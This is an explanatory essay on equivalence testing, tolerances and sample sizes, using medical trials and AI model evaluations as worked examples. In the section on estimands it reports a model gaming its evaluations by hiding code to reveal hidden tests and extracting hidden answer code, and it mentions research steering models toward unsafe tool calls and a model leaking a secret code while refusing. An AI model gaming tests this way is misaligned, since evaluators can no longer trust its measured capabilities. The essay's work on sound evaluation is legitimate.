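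The abstract adds that "this result has not changed over time", a small instance of the error the paper describes. In 1975, 2 of 16 trials had enough power to detect a 25% difference, and in 1990, 6 of 24 did. A 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 36, so the data don't show whether practice improved. The body of the paper says, more carefully, that the figures had not consistently improved.

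The best-known warning is Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to calling a trial "negative" because the word implies that the trial has shown no difference, when it has usually only failed to show one. Their main example was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and sclerotherapy, which seals the veins with an injection. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

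According to Altman and Bland, that trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the investigators were looking for existed. A test at the 5% level has about the same chance of a significant result if there is no difference. The investigators were therefore about equally likely to report "no significant difference" in either case, so their result is almost no evidence about which case was true.

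An estimated effect close to zero doesn't establish equivalence either. Alderson (2004) discussed a trial of two programmes to reduce the spread of HIV. The rate of new infections was 0.94 times the control group's rate under one programme (95% interval 0.60 to 1.45) and 1.00 times under the other (0.63 to 1.58). The second estimate shows no difference from the control group, but its interval extends from a 37% reduction in the infection rate to a 58% increase.

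A claim that something is harmless can go wrong in the same way. Altman and Bland advise people who are told that there is "no evidence that A causes B" to ask whether there are any data at all, and then how large an effect the data can't rule out. One of their examples was the possible spread of BSE, or "mad cow disease", from cattle to people. Seven months after their article appeared, the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The same two questions apply to a safety test in which an AI system never fails, and the failure rate that the test can't rule out depends on how many chances the system had to fail.

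Researchers still make this mistake, though how often seems to vary by field. A survey of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of the evidence on a medical question, found flat claims of "no difference" or "no effect" in 259 of 1,212 abstracts (21.3%) from 2001 and 2002. Marson Smith, Ware and colleagues (2020), in *Claims of ‘no difference’ or ‘no effect’*, repeated the survey for 2017. After excluding abstracts that claimed a benefit or a harm, or that gave no data, they found such claims in 36 of 460 Cochrane abstracts (about 8%) and 13 of 218 others (6%).

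The wording was much worse in animal cognition research. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (2023) examined 278 non-significant results reported in abstracts and classed 174 (63%) as claims of no effect. Only 71 (26%) correctly stated that there was no statistically significant difference. These percentages count individual results, while the Cochrane surveys count abstracts, so the figures are not directly comparable. Hemming and Taljaard (2021) report in *Why proper understanding of confidence intervals and statistical significance is important* that many clinical trials still make the mistake even though most now publish confidence intervals, so publishing the interval is evidently not enough to prevent it.

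In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, an inconclusive trial tested the HIV drug lopinavir on patients in hospital. Its abstract reported that "no benefit was observed" and that deaths were "similar" in the two groups. StatsChat (2020), a statistics blog from New Zealand, called it natural but inaccurate to read this as "it doesn't work". The death rate was 19.2% with the drug and 25.0% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drug to 5.7 points higher.

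Lopinavir turned out to be of little or no use. The RECOVERY trial, with about 5,000 patients, later found death rates of 23% with the drug and 22% without it. But the first trial could not have shown this, because it would probably have produced a non-significant result even if the drug had prevented a fifth of the deaths.

### How much evidence a non-significant result provides

Searching a small room and not finding an elephant is excellent evidence that there is no elephant in it, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. A non-significant result is likewise some evidence against a difference, because it is more probable when there is no difference than when there is one. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable it is.

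The likelihood ratio gives the answer. It divides the probability of a non-significant result if accuracy fell by 2 points by the probability of such a result if accuracy did not change:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − error rate)

The error rate is 5%, so the ratio's denominator is always 0.95. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence against the drop. Multiplying the odds of a drop before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The table shows the result of this calculation for two readers, one who initially thought a 2-point drop as likely as no change, and one who had reason to expect the drop and gave it a probability of 90%.

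| Items | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a drop, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.87 | 47% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 34% | 82% |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 16% |

With 250 items, a non-significant result should hardly change either reader's mind. In the octreotide trial, the ratio was about 1. Ben Kuhn makes the same point on his blog with an imaginary study of whether giving blood affects heart disease. If the estimated risk ratio is 1.0 and its interval runs from 0.1 to 10, the study would probably have missed a real effect, so finding no effect is "only very weak evidence of absence".

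With 4,000 items the ratio strongly favors no change, but it doesn't settle the firm's claim. It compares only a drop of exactly 2 points with no change, while the claim is false for any change of 2 points or more in either direction. A reader's final probability also depends on their initial one. The reader who expected a drop still gives it a probability of 16%, while the other gives it 2%. A registered rule has to return the same verdict for both readers, with an error rate that doesn't depend on their prior beliefs. The equivalence test does this by limiting the risk of a false verdict to 5% whatever the true change is.

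The ratio of 0.87 is also an average over all non-significant results, and a reader who knows the actual estimate can calculate the ratio for that result. The firm's estimate in the 250-item test was −2.0 points. Data like these are about 1.6 times as probable if accuracy fell by 2 points as if it did not change. This non-significant result is therefore weak evidence for the drop, although the marketing department has cited it as evidence against one.

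*Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) goes further, arguing that even the phrase "no evidence of a difference" is wrong because any estimate other than exactly zero provides some evidence of a difference. This is true in the sense that the data fit a nonzero estimate better than they fit zero. But an estimate of −0.2 is evidence of a tiny difference at most, and it favours no change over a drop of 2 points. An equivalence claim needs evidence about differences as large as the tolerance.

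### Power calculated from the observed effect

A more technical defence is to calculate the test's power after the experiment, assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. If this "observed power" is high and the result is still non-significant, the argument goes, there is probably no effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 journals, in fields from ecology to veterinary surgery, that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment. Some statistical software, including SPSS, prints observed power alongside the test result.

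Observed power cannot do this job because the p-value already determines it. In the firm's kind of test, p = 0.32 always corresponds to an observed power of 17%, p = 0.13 to 32%, and p = 0.05 to 50%. The combination that the defence needs, a non-significant result with high observed power, therefore never occurs. (Hoenig and Heisey note that exceptions are possible for tests with skewed distributions.)

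Comparing two results in this way even gets the evidence backwards. Suppose the firm tests two updates on 1,000 items each:

| Update | Estimate | p-value | Observed power | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.62 | 8% | −2.1 to +1.1 |
| B | −1.8 | 0.07 | 44% | −3.4 to −0.2 |

Neither result is significant, and B has the higher observed power. An analyst who trusts observed power would conclude that B is better evidence of no change, even though B's estimate is much further from zero and its whole interval lies below zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

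A better version is the power approach that Schuirmann criticised, which calculates power at the tolerance and takes only the variability from the data. Moher and colleagues recommended it for negative trials whose investigators had not planned their sample size. Hoenig and Heisey reject this version too. In their example, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is just over 1, so the result narrowly misses significance. The 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01 and so includes a true value of 4, even though the test's 97.4% power to detect that value seems to rule it out.

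This example is less damaging than it looks because the equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which runs from about 0.3 to 3.7, so the result would pass with a tolerance of 4. As in the running example, 95% power at the tolerance is enough to make a non-significant result safe to treat as evidence of equivalence.

The stronger objection is that power does not account for where the estimate fell. In Freiman and colleagues' survey of 71 trials, only 4 had a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement, but the confidence intervals of 14 excluded an improvement that large. A reader who relied on power would have dismissed at least ten trials that ruled out such an improvement. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) advise biologists to interpret a non-significant result by its confidence interval, as Hoenig and Heisey also recommend.

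The blog Replication Index has defended some uses of observed effect sizes. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing Hoenig and Heisey's paper against every power calculation that uses observed effects. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) adds that researchers are wrong to trust a power calculation just because it came before the data, or to distrust one just because it came after. That seems fair, since a planned calculation can also rest on a poor guess about the effect. But it doesn't justify the argument from observed power. An equivalence claim needs no guess about the true effect, because the relevant power is the power at the tolerance, which the firm chose.

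### Adding up several inconclusive studies

Suppose the firm repeats its 250-item test three times with fresh items and gets 10 gains and 15 losses each time, as it did in the first test. Each of the four tests has p = 0.32, but combined they have 40 gains and 60 losses among 1,000 items. The estimate is still −2.0 points, but the standard error has halved to 1 point, and the drop is now significant (p = 0.046). It would therefore be misleading to report that "four separate tests found no difference".

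Four non-significant results in a row from weak tests are little evidence that there is no real loss. If the true drop is 2 points, each test has an 83% chance of missing it, and all four will miss it about 47% of the time.

Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs in patients who had had a heart attack. Only five of the trials found a significant effect, but the combined data showed a highly significant 22% reduction in deaths. Most of the trials used streptokinase, and Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for the long delay before doctors appreciated the drug's value.

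Counting verdicts fails because it weights every study equally, however little the study could have detected. Kuhn gives the example of one study with a risk ratio interval from 0.1 to 10 and another with an interval from 0.7 to 0.8. The first is compatible with almost anything, and together they provide fairly strong evidence of an effect. But a reader who counts verdicts would call the evidence mixed, because only the second study is significant.

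Inconclusive studies can, however, together support a claim of equivalence if the analyst combines their data. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* makes the general point that several underpowered studies may provide sufficient evidence in a meta-analysis, which pools their estimates. Suppose the firm runs sixteen tests of 250 items each. No single test can support its claim, because each 90% interval extends about 3.3 points to either side of the estimate. Pooling the tests gives an estimate based on 4,000 items, with an interval that extends only about 0.8 points to either side. A pooled estimate close to zero would support the claim, while one close to −2 would be good evidence that the model got worse. Most of the sixteen tests would probably be non-significant in both cases, so counting verdicts can't reliably distinguish them.

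A pooled estimate can also be inconclusive, and its reliability depends on which studies it includes. Journals tend to publish significant results, which makes effects look larger than they are. A firm that wants to show its update did no harm has the opposite incentive, because leaving out two or three bad runs would move the pooled estimate towards zero. The runs also need to measure the same quantity. For example, Dhuri's pooled result for four coding agents described none of them well. A firm that plans to pool its runs should therefore register which ones it will include before seeing any of their results.

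## Fixing the quantity to be estimated and the tolerance

The firm claims that its update "changed accuracy by less than 2 points," but "accuracy" could refer to several quantities, and nobody has yet explained why the limit is 2 points and not 1 or 5. If the firm chooses the quantity or the limit after seeing the results, it can pick one that gives the verdict it wants.

### What an estimand has to specify

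The table shows what the firm might register for its coding model, and how the result could shift if it left a part open.

| Part | Example of a registered choice | If left open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release of each version and its sampling settings | The provider changes the model under the same name |
| Task population | Python requests from customers, drawn at random from the June logs | An analyst drops a category that went badly |
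| Prompting and tools | The prompt customers get, with code execution and a fixed token limit | One version gets a better prompt or more room |
| Scoring rule | An answer counts if it passes every hidden test | Partial credit rescues a poor result |
| Refusals, failed runs and cheating | Refusals and cheating count as failures; the firm repeats a run once if its own server crashed | Awkward runs disappear from the count |
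| Summary measure | The difference between the shares of items solved | A ratio or an average looks better |
| Unit of analysis | The item, averaged over repeated runs | Repeats make the sample look larger than it is |

If a language model does the grading, the scoring rule should specify its version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. Its average score also rose, but the average alone would not have shown that the model had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. If a firm upgraded its grader between testing the old and new versions of its product,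 its results would combine the effects of both changes.

Two current graders can also disagree widely. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, altered the internal activations of language models to make them more or less likely to carry out harmful requests with software tools. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 429 of 800 responses unsafe before the change and 120 after it. Grok 4.5, grading the same responses, counted 146 and 47. The reduction is about 39 percentage points with the first grader and 12 with the second. As a proportion of the original rate, it is 72% and 68%, so a claim about the relative reduction would depend much less on the grader.

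Refusals need their own rule because a refusal can be right, wrong or irrelevant. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) presents a small benchmark that tests whether models can tell a real instruction from one merely quoted in a document or email. On one item, a model refused to reveal a secret code and then repeated the code while explaining its refusal. This response would be scored as safe under a rule that counts refusals but as a failure under one that counts leaks.

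The graders in PRISM occasionally declined to assess sensitive material or returned an invalid answer, which left some responses without a score. Bonás and colleagues treated these labels as missing instead of counting the responses as safe. They also calculated how far the effect could move if every missing label had gone one way or the other.

The unit of analysis determines how much evidence there is. Each main condition in PRISM has 800 responses from 40 scenarios, each run four times in each of five languages, and the scenarios fall into only 19 families of related requests. After one change to its activations, Qwen3.5-9B made unsafe tool calls in 76.5% of responses. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of about 74% to 79%. Resampling whole families gives 68% to 81%, which is a better guide to how the model would respond to new kinds of request.

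### How cheating moved a time horizon from 11 hours to over 270

METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's usual set-up, Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any earlier public model. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

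| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as a success | over 270 hours | none reported |

These three estimates measure different quantities. Counting cheating as failure measures what Sol gets done within the rules, so it gives no credit for a task that Sol could have solved honestly but didn't. Counting it as success measures what Sol can get the scoring to accept. Discarding the cheating attempts measures performance only where Sol didn't cheat, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a long horizon.

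The choice of how to count cheating can reverse a comparison. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol comes out slightly below or far above it depending on that choice.

METR already had a standard rule, so nobody could accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours to suit a conclusion, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The rule still depends on detecting the cheating, and the interval under it is wide. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to include them in the estimand. METR's view that Sol was not far beyond other leading models rested on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

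An evaluator who expects cheating can register one treatment of it as primary and the others as checks. The registration should also state what happens if their results differ, for example that the claim counts as supported only if it passes under all of them.

### Justifying the tolerance

The most direct way to justify a tolerance is to calculate what a difference would cost. Suppose the update would save the firm $60,000 a month in computing, customers send a million coding requests a month, and each extra failure costs about $2 in support and lost business. A drop of 3 points would mean 30,000 extra failures a month and cancel the saving. The tolerance therefore has to be below 3 points, and setting it at 2 leaves some room for error in the cost figures.

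Often nobody has done such a calculation, and the people responsible judge what they could accept. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, describe an audit at the British Columbia Cancer Registry, where language models help decide which pathology reports describe tumours that belong in the registry. They designed the audit as an equivalence trial between the models and human experts. They set the tolerance at 2 percentage points because a difference that small "would be acceptable to us". They know the registry's work, so their judgment deserves some weight, but outsiders could check it more easily if it came with an estimate of what happens when the registry misses a tumour.

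An outside anchor is a difference whose importance people already understand, such as a past drop in accuracy that led customers to complain. The variation between two runs of the same system is a poor anchor, because it determines how small a difference a test can detect, not how large a difference is harmless. Zhang and Yang had each grader score the proposals twice and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order. For most graders the agreement was between 0.68 and 0.82, but for the older Mistral it was only 0.34. On all three pairs, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, so the changes were more than noise. But tolerances based on this variation would be looser for less reliable systems, and the older Mistral would get the loosest limit.

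Drug trials often set the tolerance as a fraction of a known effect. If a new drug is compared only with an established one, "not much worse" must at least mean that the new drug still beats a placebo. The same reasoning applies to safety filters. Suppose earlier tests showed that a filter reduces the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, with an interval for the reduction of 24 to 36 percentage points. The developer wants to switch to a cheaper filter and claim that it is "no worse".

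1. Take the cautious end of the interval, 24 points. A new filter that lets through 24 points more attacks than the old one may be doing nothing at all.
2. Decide how much of the effect the new filter must keep. If it must keep half, the tolerance is 12 points.
3. Check the result against the harm. Here the new filter could let through almost 22% of attacks instead of 10%, which the developer may well find unacceptable.

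The calculation gives an upper limit on the tolerance, but the harm may be severe enough to require a smaller one. The calculation assumes that the old filter still works as well as it did in the earlier tests. If attackers have since learned to evade it, a new filter that matches the old one may offer little protection.

Convention is the weakest justification for a tolerance, but at least nobody chose a conventional limit to fit the case. The range of 0.80 to 1.25 for generic drugs is a familiar example. When choosing how strongly to alter each model in PRISM, Bonás and colleagues set the same limit for all of them, a drop of at most 5 points in accuracy on ordinary tool tasks. They checked this on 86 tasks, where 5 points is about four tasks, and applied the limit to the observed drop, not to an interval. As they acknowledge, passing such a check doesn't establish non-inferiority.

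### Absolute or relative, one side or two

The cancer registry's tolerance of 2 points is looser than it looks. Gondara and colleagues assumed that the experts were right 98% of the time, so a model that is 2 points worse would make twice as many errors. The next table compares an absolute tolerance of 2 points with a relative tolerance that allows failures to rise by a quarter.

| Old failure rate | Highest rate within 2 points | Increase | Highest rate within a quarter more | Difference |
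|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 times | 25% | 5 points |
| 2% | 4% | 2 times | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 11 times | 0.25% | 0.05 points |

An absolute tolerance suits a claim about total cost, since each extra failure costs about the same whatever the starting rate. It is a poor choice for rare and serious failures, because a tolerance of two percentage points would let a failure rate rise from 0.2% to 2.2%. A relative tolerance avoids this problem, but it can be too lax at high rates and is very demanding at low ones, where measuring a difference of 0.05 percentage points takes a very large number of items. The registration should state the tolerance in both forms at the expected failure rate, so that readers can see what it permits.

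Whether to limit the difference on one side or both depends on which changes do harm. A more accurate coding model harms nobody, so the firm could register only "no more than 2 points worse". A replacement grader needs limits on both sides, because being too harsh or too lenient distorts results. Zhang and Yang note that people commonly expect newer graders to be harsher. A one-sided check for harshness would have passed Qwen 3.6, whose scores moved in the opposite direction.

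The upper and lower limits need not be equal. For a model's refusals of dangerous requests, a developer might tolerate an increase of 5 points but a decrease of only half a point. The developer has to fix both limits in advance. Otherwise an analyst who saw a large gain could change the claim from equivalence to "no more than 2 points worse" and turn an inconclusive result into a success.

### How small losses add up

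Suppose a firm releases five updates, each 1.9 points less accurate than the last. The firm can truthfully say that each update "changed accuracy by less than 2 points", but a model that started at 80% is now at 70.5%, and the firm has never announced a loss. Relative tolerances compound in a similar way, since five successive falls to 80% of the previous level leave 33% of the original.

Large tests don't prevent this. If each update loses exactly 1 point and the firm tests it on 10,000 items, the equivalence test passes about 94% of the time. In about 72% of cases, all five updates pass, and the firm loses 5 points with a valid certificate for every step.

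The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. Suppose the firm also registers that no version may be more than 2 points worse than the original. The second update with a 1.9-point loss brings the total loss to 3.8 points, and the test against the original will wrongly pass it in at most 5% of runs. This requires the firm to keep the original model, or at least its answers to the test items, and to leave the grader unchanged. If an update really improves the model, the firm should make that version the new reference, because otherwise a later update could lose the whole gain and still pass.

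The firm could instead divide the tolerance among the planned updates, allowing each a loss of 0.4 points. The total loss would stay below 2 points, but each test would need about 25 times as many items for the same power, because its tolerance is five times smaller.

### Tolerances chosen after the data

For any result, an analyst can calculate the smallest tolerance that would have passed the equivalence test:

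smallest passing tolerance = distance of the estimate from zero + 1.645 × standard error

The smallest tolerance that would support equivalence is 2.6 points for the firm's estimate of −1.0 from 1,000 items, and 5.3 points for its estimate of −2.0 from 250 items. Some tolerance is always large enough, so an analyst who can choose it afterwards can declare equivalence whatever the data. The calculation is still useful because it shows which differences the data rule out, and readers can compare that figure with their own tolerance.

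Instead of fixing a tolerance, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the smallest tolerance at which the result would pass. The study altered the internal activations of language models in some runs, left them untouched in others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an untouched one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. The result was about 50.07% over 11,216 pairs of runs, and the smallest passing tolerance was 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara argues that this method removes the researcher's choice of tolerance. Leaving the tolerance unfixed does little harm here, since hardly anyone would consider an advantage of 0.15 points important.

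However, the bound applies only to the estimand it was calculated for. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable run, so it scored exactly 50%, but the confidence it attached to that answer separated altered from untouched runs 64.7% of the time. The claim that the models' answers don't reveal the change is therefore well supported, but the broader claim that nothing they report reveals it is false for at least one model. Constant answers probably also tighten the bound, because they add runs that score exactly at chance with no variation.

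Zhang and Yang are more careful to call their figures "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence, because they derived them from the data. One of their tests examined whether old and new graders would agree more if both received the same background facts. The facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude an effect of 0.143 or more. Whether 0.143 is small depends on the size of the gaps between versions that the facts were supposed to explain. Those gaps were about 0.3 standard deviations, so the facts could still account for nearly half of them. The bound therefore rules out the idea that the facts close the gap, but it doesn't show that their effect is negligible. In another test, based on 40 proposals, the bound on a correlation was 0.412, so the relationship could still be substantial.

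PRISM is the most instructive case because a reviewer suggested the tolerance after the researchers had seen the main results. Bonás and colleagues tested whether two ways of working out how to alter a model had the same effect, one using labels from the model's own responses and the other using labels from a compressed copy. Their planned tests found no clear difference, and they correctly wrote that this showed neither superiority nor equivalence. With the reviewer's tolerance of 7 percentage points, all five comparisons passed.

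They label this analysis exploratory and say that nobody had established 7 points as negligible. Their results give reason to doubt that it is. In Ministral-3-8B, the first method changed the rate of unsafe calls by only about 6 points in either direction, so a second method that did nothing would have differed from it by about 6 points and fallen within the tolerance. The choice of interval also matters. The exploratory analysis used 98% intervals. The planned analysis had used wider ones to allow for 18 comparisons, and one of those runs from −7.01 to +3.15, just past the limit.

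In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary AI hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Some systems offered a right of appeal, the option of a human evaluation from the start, or an independent bias audit. If people value these features only for correcting mistakes, the features should matter more when mistakes are common. Before examining the data, the researchers posted a registered plan to treat a change of less than 0.05 in a feature's effect on the probability of choosing a system as negligible.

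All three features passed. Human involvement in the decision, which Wang and colleagues tested in the same way, did not, so a result could miss the registered limit. They describe the limit of 0.05 as a substantive judgment. Registration prevented them from fitting it to the results but could not make it right for every feature. They were wise to report results under stricter and looser limits too, because 0.05 is not equally strict for every feature. The right of appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.156, so 0.05 is about a third of its effect. The bias audit raised it by only 0.068, so its effect could have changed by almost three quarters and still have counted as stable. The appeal and the human option also passed at 0.03.

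A tolerance suggested by one set of data can be registered for the next. After seeing much of their data, Zhang and Yang devised a check for new graders, with limits they describe as set by convention. They then froze the limits and applied them to OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions put 12.5% of the 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, above the 10% limit. In a larger pool the disagreement was 33%, which confirmed the check's result.

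### The case against thresholds

Reynolds planned, and later dropped, thresholds for a study of whether models change their behaviour when an instruction comes from a source with the authority to give it. The thresholds required the lower end of the 95% interval for the effect to exceed 0.20 in at least three of four base scenarios, and models to be right at least 90% of the time in each condition. Reynolds now calls the form of this rule a mistake because it selects estimates that are too large.

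Suppose the true effect is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.10. The interval lies entirely above 0.20 only if the estimate is above about 0.40, which happens in 17% of studies. The estimates in those studies average 0.45, so someone who read only the studies that passed would overestimate the effect by half.

Equivalence tests select for estimates near zero instead of large ones. If the firm's update lowers accuracy by 1 point, it passes a test with 1,000 items about 17% of the time, and the estimates in those runs average almost exactly zero. A passing result therefore makes the update appear to cause no loss, rather than a loss within the tolerance.

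Reynolds keeps the numbers but uses them to plan the study. The 0.20 is now the smallest effect worth acting on and the 0.90 is a target for precision, and they determine how many scenarios and repeats the study needs. Reynolds will report one pooled estimate with an interval, and decisions will depend on stated losses. Pooling pulls noisy results towards the average. In Reynolds's pilot, hiding the answer key from three AI graders reduced one grader's agreement with the human labels by 16.7 points, but pooling the three graders lowered the estimate of that drop to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7.

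The inflation affects the size of the estimate more than the verdict. In the example above, the effect exceeds 0.20, so the conclusion is true in every study that passed. The error comes from quoting 0.45 as the size of the effect, or from publishing only the studies that passed. A registration can prevent both by requiring the estimate and interval from every test, whether it passes or not. More data also reduces the inflation. With a standard error of 0.03, about 92% of studies pass and their estimates average 0.305.

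Pooling works well if the cases resemble one another, but it can hide a case that really is different, such as the one coding agent that the rules file harmed in Dhuri's study.

A drop of 1.9 points is hardly different from one of 2.1, so any threshold can be criticized as arbitrary. This is a good reason to publish the interval, so that a customer who can tolerate only 1 point can reach a different verdict. But the firm still has to release the update or hold it back, so it needs a cut-off even if it states losses instead of a tolerance. If each failure costs the firm $2 and the saving is $60,000 a month, the cut-off is 3 points.

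## How much data an equivalence claim needs

The firm has registered a tolerance of 2 points and plans to test its update on 1,000 items. Even if the update changed nothing, this test would support the equivalence claim only about 28% of the time, because the claim passes only if gains and losses differ by three items or fewer, and chance alone usually produces a larger gap. The firm can work this out before running the test, and can use the same reasoning to find how many items it needs.

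### Deriving the sample size

The required sample size depends on the share of items on which the two versions disagree, the tolerance, the error rate and the power. Suppose there is no true difference and the firm wants an 80% chance of a positive verdict.

1. The standard error is √(disagreement / items).
2. To pass both one-sided tests at 5%, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit.
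3. The estimate can miss by being too high or too low. For a total failure rate of 20%, each kind of miss may happen in 10% of runs. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.28 standard errors above its true value in 10% of runs, and equally often that far below it.
4. Each limit must therefore be 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors from zero. Setting the tolerance equal to this distance and solving for the number of items gives:

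items = disagreement × (1.645 + 1.28)² / tolerance²

With 10% disagreement and a tolerance of 0.02, the firm needs about 2,140 items. The next table gives the requirement for other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Disagreement | Tolerance of 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 270 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 540 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,070 |

The number of items needed doubles if the disagreement doubles and quadruples if the tolerance is halved. The formula uses a normal approximation, which fails if only a few items change outcome, so claims about rare failures need a different calculation.

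Running both versions on the same items takes much less data than testing each on its own random sample. With separate samples, the firm would need about 6,850 items per version if both were right 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practical.

The assumption of no true difference is optimistic, since most updates change something. If the update really costs 1 point, the estimates cluster halfway to the lower limit, and the distance that matters is the tolerance minus the true difference. Nearly all failures now occur at the nearer limit, so that limit can have the whole 20%, and 0.84 replaces 1.28:

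items = disagreement × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (tolerance − true difference)²

| True change | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,140 |
| 0.5 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 6,180 |
| 1.5 points | 24,700 |
| 1.9 points | 618,000 |
| 2 points or more | no number is enough |

The number of items needed grows without limit as the true change approaches the tolerance. A firm that expects to lose about a point should plan for 6,180 items, because with 2,140 it would probably get an inconclusive result even if its claim is true.

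### Disagreement in compressed models

To make a language model cheaper to run, developers often compress it by storing its weights with fewer bits, then describe the result as "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines how much evidence supports such descriptions. It includes 1,707 paired comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

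The median comparison showed a net accuracy difference of 2.2 points, but 12% of items had changed between right and wrong, about five times as many. Gains and losses had mostly cancelled out. The ratio was almost the same for community-made compressions of 2023-era models and for a vendor's later releases, although the later ones changed only about a third as many items. (If one calculates the ratio separately for each comparison, the median is lower, at 3.85.)

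In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of them they got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. A report of "no change in accuracy" would have been true, but a user who relied on particular answers would have noticed the changes. An equivalence claim about accuracy covers only the net difference, so a firm whose customers depend on consistent answers needs a separate claim, with its own tolerance, about the share of items that change.

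With a tolerance of 2 points, the equivalence test passed in 4.9% of the older comparisons and 17.2% of the newer ones. About 71% of all comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. Many of them covered a single subject within a larger benchmark and had few items. The sample includes only comparisons that happened to be public, so the percentages don't describe compression in general.

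An easier benchmark can need more items than a harder one if it has more disagreement. Median disagreement was 4.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14.0% on MMLU, a broader and easier exam. MMLU therefore needs almost three times as many items for the same tolerance.

### Checking the formula

Singh's sample-size formula has the same form as the first one above and also assumes no true difference, but it uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. At 10% disagreement, it gives 1,546 items rather than about 2,140.

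With 1,546 items, each one-sided test passes in 80% of runs, but equivalence requires both to pass. When the true difference is zero, the estimate is too low in 20% of runs and too high in another 20%, so the power is about 60%, not the stated 80%. Lakens splits the allowed failure rate between the two tests. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same split when the true difference is zero and keeps the unsplit version for other true differences.

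Singh's appendix correctly justifies the other number in the formula, 1.645. Each one-sided test runs at 5%, and using the two-sided value of 1.96 would have inflated every sample size by about 27%. The appendix gives no separate reason for 0.84, which would be right for a claim of "no worse than" because that claim involves only one test. Singh warns that the sample sizes are lower bounds if the true difference isn't zero, but they are too low even when it is zero.

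All the requirements in the paper should be about 39% higher. For a tolerance of 2 points, MMLU needs roughly 3,000 items instead of 2,164, and GPQA about 1,040 instead of 749. With this correction, detecting a difference as large as the tolerance takes fewer items than establishing equivalence, contrary to a remark in the paper. At 10% disagreement, detection with 80% power takes about 1,960 items and equivalence takes 2,140. Lakens likewise finds that equivalence tests need slightly more data.

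### Sixteen published claims

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. A registered search of research papers, model cards and vendor documents found 17 claims, of which 16 were eligible. None of the 16 had declared a tolerance in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a result, such as the percentage of accuracy retained. None released item-by-item results for the tasks the claim was about, though three released them for other tasks.

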